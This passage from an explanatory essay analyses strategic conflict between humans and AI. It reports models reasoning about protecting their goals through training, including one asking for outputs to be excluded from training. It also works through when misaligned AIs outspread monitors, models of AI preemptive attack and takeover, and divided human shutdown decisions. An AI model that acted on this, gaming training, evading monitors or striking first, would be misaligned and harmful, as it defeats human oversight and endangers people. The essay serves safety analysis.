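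Some evidence suggests that models think about this kind of influence. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes ordinary tests of the language model GLM-5.3 at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. The model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models, although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes asked for an output to be left out of training, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

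A misaligned model that reasoned like this could behave well during training to preserve its goals, then pursue them later. But GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The behaviour was also only occasional, and Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of seeking rewards and reasoning about how training worked. A model that tries to influence its own next version may still have no interest in helping or taking risks for a model that another company trained from scratch.

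### Which AIs would spread

If AIs do not form a single party, humans might be able to use some of them to restrain others. Part of Mohseni's model examines whether the AIs on the human side would last. It assumes that AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs keep less because they leave humans a share, so misaligned AIs, which leave humans nothing, spread faster unless they suffer some penalty. The penalty could come from monitors, developers who retire a misaligned AI, or customers who stop using it.

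Misaligned AIs spread if their expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that aligned AIs give up. Suppose aligned AIs give 10% of their resources to humans. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs and take half the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 15%, and misaligned AIs die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the expected penalty is 7.5%, and misaligned AIs spread.

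The result is less stable if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population. As misaligned AIs spread, more of the monitors are misaligned and fail to catch the rest. With a 30% detection rate at the start, misaligned AIs take over if they make up more than a third of the population and die out if they make up less. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

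One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect humans either. When several AIs care about people, each benefits from what the others give them and so has less reason to give. If AIs that keep more resources also multiply faster, one AI that has resources but cares too little about humans can leave them no better off than before AI, or worse off. Competition between AIs for human help raises what humans can charge, but only up to the value of that help.

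All this depends on how AIs spread. At present, developers decide which models to copy, and they can stop copying one they know is misaligned. Mohseni's result is most worrying if the misalignment is hard to detect, or if the model is too profitable to withdraw.

### Humans want different things

Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player partly because the law helps them act together. It backs a company's decision to shut down its own AI, and it gives millions of people the same expectations about what others will do, so they can coordinate without much discussion. This works best within one country, because no world government can enforce a decision on everyone.

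People also have different things to lose, so Schelling's condition for unequal sides gives a different limit for each person. The figures below are only illustrations.

| | Loss from shutting down a harmless AI | Loss from holding back before an attack | Chance of attack above which it wants a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that owns the AI | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| The company's government | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
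| Country that gains little from AI | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5% |

At a 2% chance of attack, only the country that gains little from AI wants a shutdown, and it may have no way to get one except sabotage. If all three countries have to agree, there is no shutdown until the chance reaches 20%, but if any of them can act alone, the AI has to expect one at 0.5%. Humanity could be much slower or much quicker to attack than its average member would like, depending on who can act without the others.

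The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed on 9 November 2026, shows that human agreement is still only partial. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was signed by six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

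The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, notes that others can still join. A government that declined to sign might still help stop a rogue AI in an emergency. But without the two countries that lead in AI, the signatories could not be sure that a model they all considered dangerous would be shut down everywhere.

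Some people might take the AI's side. Salib and Goldstein point out that a capable AI could persuade humans to help it, or gain resources by making them promises. They also note that two rival groups of humans could each align an AI to their own interests, which would bring the AIs into conflict. Such a war would have humans and AIs on both sides, so "AI against humanity" would describe it poorly.

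Division also weakens humans in bargaining. Mohseni considers an AI that needs something it can buy from any of several identical groups of people. The groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell. A group or coalition can do better if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, a small group of this kind stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can do almost everything without people. Everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. They would also depend on that small group, which might care more about keeping its own deal than about protecting them.

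### How division can start a war

A divided humanity may struggle to organise a first strike, but it may struggle just as much to reassure an AI that none is coming, because its members cannot make believable promises on each other's behalf. Suppose ten governments and companies could each shut an AI down, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so without cause. The AI then faces a 40% chance that at least one of them will. That exceeds the AI's 33% limit in the earlier example of two unequal sides, so it attacks, even though each of the ten is very likely to leave it alone.

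Division among AIs creates the same problem for humans. If ten different AIs each have a 1% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is almost 10%, while the humans in that example could tolerate only about 2%. An AI might also strike early because it feared that another AI would take over first, and human promises to leave it alone would not remove that motive.

How each side makes decisions also matters. Schelling noted that a group that votes can fall into the spiral of fear that the single rational players in his basic game avoid. We could construct an example with only three officials on each side, deciding by majority vote.

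Nobody knows in advance which three officials will be on duty. Officials differ in how much danger they will tolerate before voting to attack, with limits spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each side also has a 20% chance of attacking without cause. A single leader with the middle limit, 50%, would wait, because a 20% danger is below that limit. But one official in five would vote to attack, so there is about a 10% chance that at least two of the three will. This raises each side's total chance of attacking to 28%. The other side's officials respond to the higher figure, and the chance rises to 36%, then 43%, and eventually to certainty.

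If the chance of an attack without cause were 10%, the danger would settle at about 17%. It would spiral out of control only if that chance were above about 11%. Larger votes are steadier, because the result among thousands of voters would almost always match the middle voter's view. The risk is greatest where a few people or a few AIs with very different views decide in a hurry.

Outsiders can add to the danger. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark. Each may shoot on sight because the figure ahead could be a burglar or the other watchman. Both would be safer if they agreed to hesitate, but neither will wait long when there might be a real burglar. Schelling also mentioned work on third parties that start a war between two others with an attack whose source is unclear. For example, a criminal group could stage a cyberattack that looked like the work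 of an AI, or an AI could make two governments suspect each other.

### When nobody knows how many players there are

The watchmen know that there may be a burglar, but the agent studied in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) has found one other agent and can never be sure that there are no more nearby. The paper examines the "dark forest" argument, best known from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. Of the 16 earlier treatments Dam reviewed, ten assume that the agents know everyone involved. Dam also places Schelling's game in this group.

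The agent in Dam's model tries to survive as many steps as possible. It can strike the agent it has found, collaborate with it, or do neither. In the main example, it knows that the other agent will attack at every later step, with a 99% chance of destroying it each time. Its own strike has a 90% chance of removing the attacker. If nobody attacks, it has a 90% chance of surviving each step. With no third agent around, it can expect to survive 2.63 of the next three steps, counting the present one, if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is better by 0.722 steps.

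But an unseen agent might punish it for striking, or might have removed the attacker and helped it if it had held back. At most, this could make doing nothing better by almost 0.9 steps. Striking is therefore sure to remain the better bet only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is no more than

0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 44.5%.

The limit falls to 39.8% when the agent looks six steps ahead instead of two, and to 3.9% when it looks 200 steps ahead. The limit is also below 50% for collaborating and for doing nothing, so the result does not favour peace over war. Striking may still be better above the limit, depending on what the agent believes unseen agents would do. Dam recommends no course of action.

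Unseen agents can even make striking safer than doing nothing. In another of Dam's examples, the strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it before a strong enemy would. The strong enemy is then slightly less likely to find the agent still there, which is enough to make it use its only attack elsewhere. The agent survives an expected 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

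Dam's central assumption fits a conflict with AI fairly well, because humans could not be certain that they had found every hidden copy of an AI, and an AI could not be certain which other AIs were watching it. On Earth, an unseen party could respond almost at once. Dam's model gives the lowest limits in this case, and higher ones when distance delays a reply. For a party looking six steps ahead, the limit rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if no reply can arrive until five steps later.

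Other assumptions fit less well. An AI might care more about its goals than about its own survival, and people also care about more than their own survival. Dam's model also allows unseen agents to be of any strength and to help or attack for any reason. If the agent could rule out help from strangers, the limit for striking when it looks 200 steps ahead would rise from 3.9% to 47.4%. Humans and AIs would know more about each other than two distant civilisations do. For example, a powerful AI needs a lot of computing equipment, which is hard to hide, so humans could rule out many of the unseen opponents the model allows.

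An AI planning an attack would have particular reason to worry about unseen parties, since humans might have other AIs guarding against it. Humans could add to its uncertainty by keeping the number and location of those guards secret, but they would have to reveal that the guards existed, because an AI that never suspected them would not be deterred. However, an AI that did not know how many guards there were might also overestimate the danger it faced and therefore strike sooner.
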